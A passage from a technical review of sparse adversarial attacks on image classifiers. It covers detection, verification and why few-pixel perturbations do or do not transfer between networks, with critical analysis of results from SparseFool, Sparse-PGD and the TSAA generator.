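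FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the five-pixel cases on the fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier verifier. On convolutional networks the figures were 85.9% and 61.4%, and FocusBranch took 151 seconds on average. This is fast progress on a problem where five-hour runs recently failed. The tests were still small, covering 13 networks, 100 images in total from two sets of small greyscale pictures, and ten images from CIFAR-10. Five pixels is also only a quarter of the number attackers are usually allowed to change on CIFAR-10, and the number of possible pixel sets grows steeply with each extra pixel.

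### Detecting attacked images

A defender can also leave the classifier as it is and watch for suspicious inputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. It measures how widely the features spread across the batch and how much each image's features shift when small random noise is added. Attacked images tend to lie near a decision boundary, so their features should shift more.

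The detector sets its alarm threshold by repeatedly shuffling the clean and incoming images together and recording how large a difference arises by chance. This guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% on clean batches drawn from the same source as the reference set. Accuracy on individual images doesn't change. But the test reacts to any shift in the data, so new lighting or a different camera could also set it off.

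USAD detected every batch of 50 CIFAR-10 images when Sparse-PGD had changed 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels (1.0% to 9.8%) in every image. Detection is easier when the whole batch is attacked. In a test with dense attacks, the detection rate fell to 90% when three fifths of the batch was clean and to 35% when four fifths was. USAD would therefore be unlikely to catch a single altered image in ordinary traffic, and an alarm doesn't identify which image caused it.

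Zhou and colleagues also applied the detector to a sparse attack on action-recognition videos, treating the 40 frames of a clip as the batch. It caught 81.5% of the attacked clips with no false alarms. The test compared each clip with clean frames from the same action class, but a defender may not know the class in advance.

The test of an attacker who knows about the detector used a dense attack that raises the classifier's loss and lowers the detection score at the same time. With ten images per batch, detection dropped from 100% to 81.8%, and with 20 or more it stayed above 99%. The experiment was not repeated with sparse changes. The dense result is a poor guide to how well the detector would hold up against them, because a sparse attacker has fewer pixels with which to disguise the features but can change each one much more.

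## Why a perturbation made for one model can fool another

A transfer attack succeeds if a change built on the source model also fools a victim model that the attacker never queried. This is surprising because two networks with different architectures and different random starting weights have no parameters in common. According to the main explanations, such networks still become sensitive to the same things. But researchers developed these explanations for dense attacks, and there are good reasons to doubt that they apply to changes of a few pixels.

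### Fragile features that many models learn

The best-known explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

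It is also robust if the correlation survives the worst change that the attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. The argument about transfer then runs as follows:

1. Image datasets contain many features that predict the label but that a small change can reverse.
2. Ordinary training makes a model rely on them, because it rewards accuracy and nothing else.
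3. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features.
4. A change that reverses one of these features therefore misleads both models.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist, and whether models use them, by relabelling a training set. For each CIFAR-10 image, they picked a class at random, added a small dense perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabelled the image as that class. Almost every label in the new set looks wrong to a person. A fresh network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, they chose the new label by a fixed rule, so that a network relying on the visible content would consistently predict the wrong class. Accuracy on the unaltered test images was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore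 contain something that helps to classify real images.

The evidence that different models learn the *same* fragile features is weaker. Ilyas and colleagues trained several architectures on images perturbed for a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images. This result fits the explanation well, but it is a correlation across a handful of networks.

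Not every adversarial example exploits non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Nakkiran constructed some that do not. They do not transfer, and a model trained on them learns nothing that generalises. An attack can therefore succeed through a feature that many models share or through a quirk of one model, and the source model's wrong answer looks the same in both cases. Repeating the relabelling experiment with 20-pixel changes would help to show which of the two sparse attacks exploit.

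*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes the sharp division between robust and non-robust features, arguing that both rely on the same underlying patterns. It uses this idea to build targeted attacks that transfer well. If that is right, the patterns two models share may be more familiar to people than they look, such as a faint trace of an ear or a wheel.

Training on similar data may not be enough for an attack to transfer between models. *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* (2020) compares models trained with a convex loss, which penalises a bad error more than a slight one, with models trained on the 01 loss, which counts errors. Attacks built on convex models worked better against other convex models than against 01-loss models. The training objective therefore seems to affect which weaknesses a model acquires. But the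 01-loss models may just be harder to fool, in which case the result is weaker evidence about shared features.

### Decision boundaries that lie close together

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues found in 2017 that the decision boundaries of different models tend to lie close together. Suppose an image crosses the source's boundary after moving a distance of 1 in some direction, and the victim's boundary lies at 1.1 in the same direction. A push of 1.2 then fools both models. On handwritten digits, the researchers estimated that the directions that fool a model span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant part of it. They also gave examples in which attacks do not transfer, so transfer doesn't follow automatically from learning a task.

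A shared space of harmful directions is less useful to a sparse attacker, because models can share many dense directions without sharing any sparse ones. A 28 by 28 image of a digit has 784 pixels. In a typical 25-dimensional space of changes to those pixels, an attacker can combine directions to cancel the changes to at most 24 pixels, so even the sparsest change in the space alters 760. Real harmful directions are not typical in this sense, however, and an attack only needs to point partly into the shared space.

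Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017) extended the evidence to ImageNet. Untargeted attacks transferred easily, but targeted attacks rarely kept their target class unless the attacker built them using several source models at once. They also found that the decision boundaries of different networks lined up well even though the networks' gradients were almost perpendicular to each other. Gradients at the original image can therefore be poor predictors of where two models agree further from it.

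### Gradient alignment and the choice of source

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much damage a transferred change should do. Write $\hat g$ for the gradient of the source's loss and $g$ for that of the victim. If the loss is roughly linear, the best change of Euclidean size $\varepsilon$ on the source raises the victim's loss by

$$\Delta L = \varepsilon\, \frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2} \;\le\; \varepsilon\, \|g\|_2$$

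The right-hand side is what a white-box attacker would achieve. It depends only on the victim, so a victim with large gradients is easy to fool with perturbations made on any reasonable source model. Dividing the left side by the right gives the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, which measures how well the source substitutes for the victim.

Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variance of the source model's loss, which is how much the loss at the attacked image would change if the source had trained on a different sample of the same data. If the variance is high, the attack has probably found a local dip in the loss that is specific to the source, and another model is unlikely to share it.

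Simple, strongly regularised models should therefore make better sources than complex ones. Demontis and colleagues tested this prediction by training the source and the victim on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten eights and nines. They compared simple and complex versions of five types of model, from linear classifiers to small neural networks. The simple version was the better source for every type (p < 0.01). They warn that complexity is comparable only within one type of model, so the result doesn't settle whether a ResNet makes a better source than a VGG network. The attacks on these digits were also dense rather than sparse.

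For sparse attacks, the angle between the full gradients is the wrong quantity, since the attack only uses a few entries. Demontis and colleagues note that under an L1 limit, the best linear attack changes only the values where the source's gradient is largest. The same reasoning applies to a budget of $k$ pixels. Let $G_i$ be the fall in the victim's margin when pixel $i$ changes, $\hat S_k$ the $k$ pixels that look best on the source, and $S_k$ the $k$ pixels that are best on the victim. If changing a pixel has the same colour effect on both models, the transferred attack achieves this share of the white-box effect:

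$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in \hat S_k} G_i}{\sum_{i \in S_k} G_i}$$

Two models can rank most of an image's pixels similarly and still have a low $R_k$ if their top few pixels differ. As $k$ grows, the two sets of top pixels can overlap more.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that gradients poorly predict the effect of pixel changes when their size is not capped. Alignment between two models' gradients should therefore explain the transfer of tightly capped sparse attacks better than that of uncapped ones.

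### Smoothness, and how the source trained

Later theory adds smoothness, meaning that a model's gradient changes only slowly between nearby images. *TRS* (2021) derives upper and lower bounds on transfer for perturbations of limited size, and uses them to train groups of models that are hard to fool together. Even if two models' gradients point in different directions at the original image, they may point the same way a short distance away when the loss surface is rough. If both models are smooth, their gradients still differ at nearby images and transfer stays low.

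A smooth *source* model, on the other hand, can help an attacker, because the attack is less likely to settle in a local optimum that no other model shares. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) uses this to explain why attacks made on a source with mild adversarial training often transfer better than those made on an ordinary one. Such training makes the source smoother, but too much of it makes its gradients less like those of an ordinary victim. GreedyPixel ranks pixels better with a hardened surrogate, which is consistent with this explanation.

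The same paper provides an unusually direct test of a cause, since it varies how the source trains and measures transfer to the same four architectures. The attacks were dense, with a cap of 8 out of 255:

| Training of the source | Success on the four victims |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4–93.0% |
| Mixup (blends two images), weaker setting | 49.1–74.0% |
| Mixup, stronger setting | 27.6–40.7% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another), weaker setting | 37.6–62.8% |
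| CutMix, stronger setting | 15.7–22.6% |

Changing how the source model is trained can therefore remove most of an attack's ability to transfer, so a published transfer rate partly reflects the source model's training recipe. It is harder to say which property of the source model is responsible, because mixup and CutMix change both its smoothness and the features it learns.

### Why the sparsest change may not transfer

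A sparse attack that minimizes the number of changed pixels can fail on another model for two reasons. The perturbed image usually lies just past the source model's decision boundary, so a victim model whose boundary is slightly further away will still classify it correctly. The attack also depends on changing a few exact locations, which may have much less effect on the victim's output.

A small example shows how the two problems differ. Two linear models each take four pixels as input and classify the same image correctly with a margin of 3. Fully changing a pixel lowers a model's margin by that pixel's weight. The source model's weights are 4, 2, 2 and 0, and the victim's are 1, 2, 2 and 1.

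| Pixels changed | Source margin | Victim margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 and 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −5 | −2 |

An attack that changes more pixels can transfer better than the sparsest one. In this example, changing only pixel 1 fools the source model but not the victim. Changing pixels 2 and 3 instead fools both.

The source's margin is −1 in both cases, so an attacker who looks only at the source's confidence can't tell which change will transfer. Higher confidence does help, as Demontis and colleagues note for attacks in general, but using it to make up for badly chosen locations can require changing more pixels. The most confident two-pixel attack on the source changes pixels 1 and 2 (or, equally, 1 and 3). It pushes the source's margin to −3 but only brings the victim to a tie, so this approach needs a third pixel to succeed.

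The ratio $R_k$ is 0.5 for one pixel, 0.75 for two and 1 for three. The cosine between the two sets of weights is about 0.77 however many pixels are changed, so using it to predict transfer would overestimate how well one-pixel attacks work on the victim. The one-pixel attack fails partly because the victim has no pixel with a weight above 2, so changing any single pixel could not fool it. An attacker with a second source model that has a low weight on pixel 1 could avoid relying too heavily on that pixel by requiring the change to fool both sources.

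In real networks, there are several reasons why the weight of a pixel might differ from model to model:

- **Filters.** Each convolutional network learns its own first-layer filters, and many apply them at intervals of more than one pixel. The effect of an isolated pixel depends on where it falls under each filter.
- **Patch grids.** A vision transformer typically cuts the image into a fixed grid of squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and gives each position within a square its own weights.
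- **Input size.** If the victim's software halves the image by averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, an isolated change keeps only a quarter of its strength. A change that covers the whole block keeps all of it.

There is some direct evidence that exact position matters. When Vargas and Su moved successful one-pixel changes to an adjacent pixel, about two thirds of them stopped fooling the same network. Only the location changed, so the experiment tests whether position has a causal effect. The argument about transfer also depends on differences between models acting like a one-pixel shift, which the experiment doesn't show.

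### SparseFool's transfer rates against a random baseline

Modas and colleagues used 4,000 images to test how well SparseFool's changes transferred between three ImageNet networks. SparseFool could use the full range of pixel values. The bottom row of the table gives the results of a random control, which changed the same number of values in each colour channel as SparseFool's median number of changes on the same network.

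| Source | Median density | VGG-16 fooled | ResNet-101 fooled | DenseNet-161 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.18% (about 90 pixels) | 100% | 10.8% | 8.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.23% (about 115 pixels) | 25.3% | 100% | 12.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.29% (about 145 pixels) | 28.2% | 17.5% | 100% |
| Random values | matched to each victim | 18.2% | 13.2% | 14.5% |

Three of the six transfer rates are lower than the random rate for the same victim, and the other three exceed it by 4 to 10 percentage points. Most of the apparent transfer here could therefore come from the victim getting some images wrong after almost any set of pixels is changed to extreme values. The random baseline is imperfect because it pushes every chosen value to an extreme and, since it picks values separately in each channel, can change more pixels than SparseFool does. Still, the comparison makes these figures very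 weak evidence that sparse attacks exploit shared features.

Modas and colleagues instead infer from the table that the architectures share some semantic information, because the changes transfer better from larger networks to smaller ones, although they also say that the changes are "mostly network dependent". "Larger" must mean deeper here, since VGG-16 has far more parameters than the other two networks. Density is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern, because the deeper sources needed more changed pixels, and the sources rank in the same order by density as by average transfer. The test varied depth and density together, so it can't separate their effects.

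The claim about shared semantic regions is based on example images. In ImageNet images of animals, SparseFool's changes clustered around important areas such as the head, but not consistently around the eyes, ears or nose. In two images, of a Chihuahua and an ostrich, the changes for all three networks were around the important parts of the animal but were distributed differently for each network. On CIFAR-10, some changes seemed to resemble parts of the wrong class, such as plane wings on a bird or antlers on an animal that the network then classified as a deer.

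Shared features could explain this result, but so could all three networks relying mostly on the main object. Two networks can both depend on a dog's head and still be sensitive to different pixels within it. A better test would move the changed pixels to other positions within the head and measure transfer again. If the region matters rather than the exact pixels, the transfer rate should barely fall.

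### Sparse-PGD on two small networks

Zhong and Liu measured transfer between two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, a VGG11 and a ResNet-18. Each attack changed 20 pixels (2.0% of the image) with no cap, and the table gives its success rate:

| Attack | VGG11 to VGG11 | VGG11 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 to VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 53.9% | 28.4% | 33.0% | 37.4% |
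| Sparse-PGD, projected | 58.0% | 43.9% | 50.8% | 48.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 64.9% | 40.0% | 52.7% | 56.7% |

The success rates in the same-architecture columns are surprisingly low, at 33 to 53%. Elsewhere in the paper, each of these attacks fooled an ordinary ResNet-18 on every image with the same budget, so an attack on the source model itself should score close to 100%. The most likely explanation is that the source and victim in those columns are separately trained copies of the same architecture. Two of the attacks also did better from ResNet-18 to VGG11 than from ResNet-18 to ResNet-18, which would be strange if the source and victim were the same model. Zhong and Liu don't explain the columns, so this is a guess.

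If this is right, retraining the same architecture would be enough to make roughly half of the sparse changes fail, and switching to a different architecture would often make only a few more fail. The best few pixels to change would then depend largely on the individual network, as the argument about overfitting implies, and filters and layer sizes would matter less than one might expect.

Sparse-PGD also transferred better than Sparse-RS in every column, but the table doesn't show why. Gradients may lead an attack to features that models share, while random search picks up quirks of the source model. Sparse-PGD may also have pushed the source further past its decision boundary, which would improve transfer too. The methods differ in several ways that affect which changes they find, and the table doesn't give the source's final margin for either. An experiment would have to match those margins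 to test whether shared features explain the difference.

### Noise that hides and noise that misleads

Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025) give a more optimistic account in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*. Their attack first makes a dense perturbation by repeatedly stepping in the direction of the gradient's signs, with a cap of 4 out of 255. It then learns a weight for every channel value, with a penalty on the number of values in use, and drops the unnecessary ones. They reason that dense perturbations transfer well because models have similar decision boundaries, so a sparse remnant of one should transfer too.

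The final step changes the size of the perturbation considerably. On a scale from 0 to 1, a surviving value $x_j$ whose dense change was at the cap moves by

$$\pm \min(x_j,\ 1 - x_j)$$

with the sign of the original dense change. A value of 0.2 becomes 0 or 0.4, and a value of 0.5 becomes 0 or 1. The original cap therefore doesn't apply to the finished attack, which can move a value by up to half the full range.

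Lin and colleagues sort the changes into two categories: "obscuring noise", which covers features of the correct class, and "leading noise", which adds features of the wrong one. In their main example, a VGG-16 network misclassifies a candle as toilet tissue. Some of the noise covers the wick, and some lies within the shape of a roll of tissue. In a second example, a ResNet-50 misclassifies a canoe as a "wing". They identified the categories with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions behind a network's prediction.

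This distinction may explain why untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones. Covering the wick could hurt any model that needs it, whereas a fake roll of tissue works only if the attacked model recognises the same false features. But two pictures with boxes drawn around the noise show only where it lies, so its effect is an inference. Lin and colleagues could have tested it by removing one category of noise at a time and checking which label each model gave.

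Their transfer rates are far higher than SparseFool's. Changes built on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 99.1% of ImageNet images, ResNet-101 on 63.3% and ResNet-152 on 55.1%. Changes built on ResNet-101 fooled the two VGG networks on 86.3% and 87.6%, and ResNet-152 on 89.9%. Transfer was strongest between closely related networks, which is consistent with the shared-features account. Pixel counts are not reported for these transfer results, but in a separate test on VGG-16, the attack changed an average of 57 channel values, or 0.04% of the total.

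Several rows for the competing attacks are hard to believe. GreedyFool fooled its own source on only 19.2% of images for VGG-19 and 9.4% for ResNet-101, although Dong and colleagues reached 94.60% on ImageNet by changing 200 pixels with no limit on how much each could change. FMN, another attack that looks for the smallest successful change, fooled its ResNet-101 source on 60.1% of images and a VGG-16 victim on 82.6%. When a change works better on another model than on its source, the reason may be more that the victim is fragile than that the two models share something, but there is no random control here to check that.

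These results also don't isolate the benefit of starting from a dense perturbation. That would take a comparison in which the same pruning method starts from random noise and ends with the same number of changed values. Lin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a single image, on which the dense attack and their four-value version of it, both built on VGG-16, led VGG-19 to the same wrong answer, "mink".

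### One sparse change for many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that an attacker adds to every image. It can't depend on the quirks of one photograph, which removes one form of overfitting, although it can still depend on the quirks of the source. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, look for a sparse direction $v$ that disturbs one of the source's hidden layers as much as possible across a set of images:

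$$\max_v \sum_x \|J(x)\,v\|_q^q \quad \text{such that } \|v\|_p = 1,\ \ \|v\|_0 \le k$$

$J(x)$ is the Jacobian of that hidden layer's outputs. Without the sparsity limit, and with $p = q = 2$, the solution for a single image is the leading singular vector of $J(x)$, the direction the layer amplifies most. Power iteration, the standard way to find this vector, repeatedly multiplies a trial direction by the Jacobian and then by its transpose. The sparse version keeps only the largest entries after each round.

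Using 256 images to fit the perturbation, the attack fooled ImageNet networks on more than 50% of images by changing 5% of the pixels, and it transferred well between models. This is consistent with the idea that early layers of different networks amplify similar patterns. The number of changed pixels could also explain the transfer, since 5% of a 224 by 224 image is about 2,500 pixels, roughly 20 times as many as SparseFool changed, and that much noise may harm any classifier.

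The two-model example suggests a way to tell these explanations apart on real networks. An attacker could build two sets of changes on the same source model, with equal pixel counts, amplitudes and final margins. One set would use the pixels that rank highest for the source, and the other would use only pixels that also rank high for a second, independently trained model. If the second set fooled a third model more often than the first, and both fooled it more often than random pixel changes of the same size, shared sensitivity to particular pixels would be the most natural explanation.

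## Training a generator to make sparse perturbations that transfer

GreedyFool, SparseFool and Sparse-PGD start a new search for every image, so each search can exploit a weakness specific to one network and one image. A generator is a second network that learns to turn an image into a perturbation in a single pass. The same weights have to work on more than a million training images, which leaves little room to learn a separate solution for each. Researchers had already built generators for dense attacks, and He, Wang and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to sparse attacks in *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*. They attributed the poor transfer of earlier sparse attacks to overfitting to the source model, and expected training on many images to reduce this overfitting.

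### How TSAA builds a perturbation

The attack, known as TSAA, needs one round of training for each source model. After that, it attacks a new image $x$ as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the image into a code $z$. Three of its layers halve the width and height, so one position in the code stands for roughly an 8 by 8 block of pixels.
2. One decoder turns the code into a proposed change for every colour channel, $p = \varepsilon\, D_1(z)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the amplitude cap.
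3. A second decoder gives each pixel a single score $q_i$ between 0 and 1.
4. Rounding turns the scores into a mask, with $M_i = 1$ if $q_i > 0.5$ and $M_i = 0$ otherwise.
5. The attacked image is $x' = x + p \odot M$.

TSAA gives each pixel one score covering all three channels, so its densities are measured in pixels. Like SAPF and Sparse-PGD, it splits the perturbation into magnitudes and a mask, but it uses a network to output both.

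Like the selection step in Sparse-PGD, rounding has no useful gradient, so TSAA rounds only about half the scores during training, chosen at random. An unrounded score of 0.6 gives its pixel 60% of the proposed change, and the gradient can reach it. He et al. describe the method this way but state the reverse in their next sentence, almost certainly by mistake, since only the unrounded scores have a useful gradient. When the attack runs, TSAA rounds every score.

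The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(m(x'),\, -\kappa\big) + \lambda_s \|M\|_1 + \lambda_q \|q - M\|_2$$

The first part is the source model's margin, cut off at $-\kappa$. He et al. set $\kappa$ to 0, so an image stops contributing to this part as soon as the source model misclassifies it. The second part penalises the size of the mask. The third pulls each rounded score towards the value it was rounded to, so 0.6 moves towards 1 and 0.4 towards 0. Without it, many scores could sit near the threshold, and the final rounding would change the perturbation substantially.

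An L1 penalty on a perturbation does not guarantee few changed pixels, as SparseFool's results showed. TSAA instead puts the penalty on the mask, because the L1 norm of a mask of zeros and ones equals its L0 count. In TSAA's experiments, a simpler design with one decoder and an L1 penalty on the perturbation itself changed 82.88% of the pixels.

The loss also shows how the generator decides which pixels are worth using. For an unrounded score, $M_i = q_i$, and while the source is still right the gradient is

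$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q_i} = \sum_c p_{ic}\, g_{ic} + \lambda_s$$

where $g_{ic}$ is the gradient of the margin. Training raises the score if the pixel's first-order gain, $-\sum_c p_{ic}\, g_{ic}$, is greater than $\lambda_s$. The coefficient $\lambda_s$ is in effect a price per pixel. At a price of $10^{-4}$, a pixel has to promise to take more than 0.0001 off the margin. Once the source errs, the first part of the loss is flat and only the price remains, so training pushes towards fewer pixels and gives the generator no reason to go far past the source's decision boundary.

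The final density cannot be predicted from $\lambda_s$, so He et al. tuned the coefficient separately for each density they wanted. Song and Jung later addressed this problem with density feedback control.

### What TSAA achieved on ImageNet

He et al. trained generators on the whole ImageNet training set, with Inception-v3 or ResNet-50 as the source model, and tested them on 5,000 validation images. Every network classified more than 90% of these images correctly, well above its usual 70% to 80%, so the sample must contain an unusually high share of easy images.

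For comparison, they ran PGD₀, SparseFool and GreedyFool with settings that changed a similar share of the pixels. GreedyFool, for instance, kept adding pixels until the wrong label led by 15, and skipped its pruning stage. The table gives the success rates with no amplitude cap:

| Source | Attack | Density | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | PGD₀ | 0.56% | 56.50% (source) | 21.95% | 23.60% | 9.69% |
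| Inception-v3 | SparseFool | 0.52% | 100% (source) | 11.76% | 24.50% | 6.96% |
| Inception-v3 | GreedyFool | 0.67% | 100% (source) | 15.09% | 26.37% | 11.94% |
| Inception-v3 | TSAA | 0.46% | 61.24% (source) | 63.76% | 85.94% | 46.22% |
| ResNet-50 | PGD₀ | 0.60% | 20.54% | 75.74% (source) | 43.50% | 16.72% |
| ResNet-50 | SparseFool | 0.66% | 27.18% | 100% (source) | 35.40% | 13.56% |
| ResNet-50 | GreedyFool | 0.75% | 29.12% | 100% (source) | 43.88% | 30.09% |
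| ResNet-50 | TSAA | 0.59% | 25.90% | 79.04% (source) | 85.96% | 60.18% |

When attacks crafted on Inception-v3 were tested on ResNet-50, TSAA succeeded about four times as often as GreedyFool and changed fewer pixels, roughly 410 rather than 600 of the 89,401 in a 299 by 299 image. These gains were large at the time, but the older attacks were weak baselines because they were designed to fool the source model by changing few pixels, not to transfer. With its default settings, GreedyFool changed 0.11% of the pixels and fooled ResNet-50 on only 2.16% of images.

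GreedyFool's changes rarely fooled the victim models, even though its setting pushed the source model well past the decision boundary. TSAA's training didn't reward going far past the boundary, yet its changes transferred much better. Stopping just past the source's boundary therefore can't be the main reason that GreedyFool's changes failed. Its choice of pixels and colours probably mattered more.

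TSAA needed to change far more pixels when each value could change by at most 10 out of 255. With Inception-v3 as the source model, it changed 14.47% of the image and fooled ResNet-50 on 45.32% of images, VGG-16 on 50.38% and DenseNet-161 on 28.98%. None of the older attacks fooled any of these three models on more than 13% of images, even though GreedyFool changed 18.19% of the image.

GreedyFool and SparseFool both transferred better than TSAA from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 when there was no cap. With a cap of 10, TSAA fooled Inception-v3 on 9.20% of images at a density of 10.52%, while the other three attacks reached 11.38% to 12.35% at densities of 9.72% to 12.64%. He and colleagues suggest that the difference in image size may be the cause, because ResNet-50 takes images of 224 by 224 and Inception-v3 takes 299 by 299. But the sizes differ just as much from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50,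 where TSAA had one of its biggest leads.

Once trained, TSAA takes 6 milliseconds per image, while GreedyFool took 63 seconds in the uncapped test with Inception-v3 as the source model. These times exclude training the generator, so TSAA saves time overall only for someone who attacks many images.

### Targeted attacks

He et al. tested two target classes, "vulture" and "bubble", with Inception-v3 as the source model and no cap on the perturbation. For "vulture", TSAA succeeded on 34.28% of images on the source and 0.08% to 0.40% on the victim models, at a density of 0.79%. For "bubble", at a density of 0.55%, it succeeded on 35.38% of images on the source, 10.38% on ResNet-50, 9.08% on VGG-16 and 3.66% on DenseNet-161. GreedyFool produced the target class for nearly every image on the source but almost never on a victim model.

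Some of the "bubble" successes may have little to do with transfer. The source model classified none of PGD₀'s altered images as "bubble", but VGG-16 gave that label to 6.50% of them and ResNet-50 to 2.25%. Some networks may tend to give that label to pictures full of bright specks. TSAA's success rate on VGG-16, 9.08%, is only slightly higher than PGD₀'s.

### A generator fitted to one image

The best test of the overfitting argument in the TSAA experiments keeps the architecture but reduces the training data to a single image. He and colleagues fitted a separate generator to each test image and compared the results with those of the generator trained on all of ImageNet. The table below shows the results with Inception-v3 as the source and no cap. Its top row gives the best result from the three older attacks on each network.

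| Attack | Density | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best older attack | 0.52–0.67% | 100% | 21.95% | 26.37% | 11.94% |
| Generator fitted to one image | 0.47% | 87.07% | 43.97% | 65.52% | 23.28% |
| Generator trained on ImageNet | 0.46% | 61.24% | 63.76% | 85.94% | 46.22% |

The single-image generator did 26 points better on the source and 20 to 23 points worse on the victims. This is good evidence that fitting one image closely reduces transfer, because a generator that was just weaker would have done worse on the source too. The density is practically the same in both rows, which rules out the number of pixels as an explanation. A result of 87.07% is not possible with 5,000 images, so He and colleagues probably used a smaller sample for this slow version.

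However, the single-image generator also transferred about twice as well as the best older attack, without using more data. On ResNet-50, this change added 22 points, and training the generator on ImageNet added another 20. The first gain was almost twice as large as the second on VGG-16, but only half as large on DenseNet-161. A large part of TSAA's advantage therefore comes from something other than the amount of data.

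The generator's architecture may explain why its perturbations transfer better. A convolutional generator applies the same filters everywhere and represents each 8 by 8 block with a compressed code, so it should produce regular patterns more easily than a handful of exact, unrelated pixels. Such patterns may depend less on features specific to the source model. He and colleagues did not test this, and the older attacks also differ from the generator in their losses and stopping rules.

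In the other ablations, changing the rounding scheme or the loss weakened the attack. When He and colleagues left all the scores unrounded during training, the density stayed at 0.47% but the success rate on the source model fell to 19.92%, presumably because the generator had learned to use partial changes that the final rounding removed. They also tried the straight-through estimator, a common method that rounds in the forward pass and ignores the rounding when computing gradients. With it, the attack fooled the source model on only 39.30% of images and changed 3.26% of the pixels. Dropping the third part of the loss doubled the density to 0.93% and lowered the success rate by 5 to 12 percentage points on all four networks.

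### How much sparsity costs

Dense generators give an idea of how much transfer TSAA gives up by changing fewer pixels. He and colleagues compared it with GAP and with a method for cross-domain perturbations, using Inception-v3 as the source and a cap of 10:

| Attack | Density | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain perturbations | 99.91% | 98.10% | 88.96% | 95.86% | 83.76% |
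| GAP | 98.98% | 91.62% | 82.42% | 86.26% | 72.14% |
| TSAA | 39.26% | 99.06% | 86.84% | 90.54% | 76.82% |
| TSAA | 27.54% | 97.82% | 70.90% | 75.82% | 54.34% |
| TSAA | 14.47% | 87.72% | 45.32% | 50.38% | 28.98% |
| TSAA | 7.98% | 71.36% | 32.82% | 36.00% | 20.60% |

He and colleagues conclude that dense attacks change many pixels unnecessarily and that sparse examples can transfer as well as dense ones. Their results support the first claim, since TSAA beat GAP on every network while changing about 40% of the pixels. The second claim holds only at about that density, which few people would call sparse. When the share of changed pixels fell from 39.26% to 14.47%, the success rate dropped by 48 points on DenseNet-161 and 42 on ResNet-50, but by only 11 on the source model. Someone who tuned the density using only the source model's success rate would therefore miss most of the loss in transfer.

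The uncapped generator altered about 410 pixels and beat the capped one, which altered about 12,900, on all three victim models. The capped generator did better on the source model, 87.72% to 61.24%. Although the uncapped perturbation altered fewer pixels, it would be about 4.5 times as large in Euclidean distance if every changed value moved as far as allowed.

### Why VGG-16 was easier to fool than the source

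The uncapped attack from Inception-v3 fooled VGG-16 on 85.94% of images, but Inception-v3 itself on only 61.24%. VGG-16 may just be easy to fool. Images it already got wrong can't explain the result, because the lowest success rate on VGG-16 in the same series of tests was 0.58%.

Several of TSAA's results suggest that much of the damage to VGG-16 requires very little success against the source model. Generators trained on two different sources fooled VGG-16 on 85.94% and 85.96% of images, although their success rates on their own sources differed by 18 points. The ablation that removed rounding from training is stronger evidence, because its generator fooled its source on only a fifth of images and still fooled VGG-16 on 50.88%.

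He and colleagues report no control with random extreme pixels, which would show how much of the damage requires a generator. The closest substitute is Modas and colleagues' random control for SparseFool, which fooled VGG-16 on 18.2% of images. TSAA changed two to three times as many pixels, so a matched control would probably score higher, though it seems unlikely to reach TSAA's 86%. The older attacks in He and colleagues' table are also evidence against a purely random effect, because with Inception-v3 as the source they changed slightly more pixels than TSAA but fooled VGG-16 on only 24% to 26% of images.

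The generator may still have learned a pattern that disrupts VGG-16 on almost any image. Swapping perturbations between images would test this. If a perturbation made for a photograph of a dog worked equally well on one of a bus, the generator would be producing something close to a universal perturbation, and its choice of pixels for each image would matter little. Keeping the mask and shuffling the colours would separately test whether the attack depends on the positions of the changed pixels or on their colours.

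### EGS-TSSA: limiting where the pixels can go

TSAA's generators perturb pixels in quite different places depending on the source model. In *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* (CVPR 2024), Ming, Ren and colleagues suspected that this hurts transfer. Their attack, EGS-TSSA, confines the perturbation to regions that matter for classification, hoping that these regions are similar across models.

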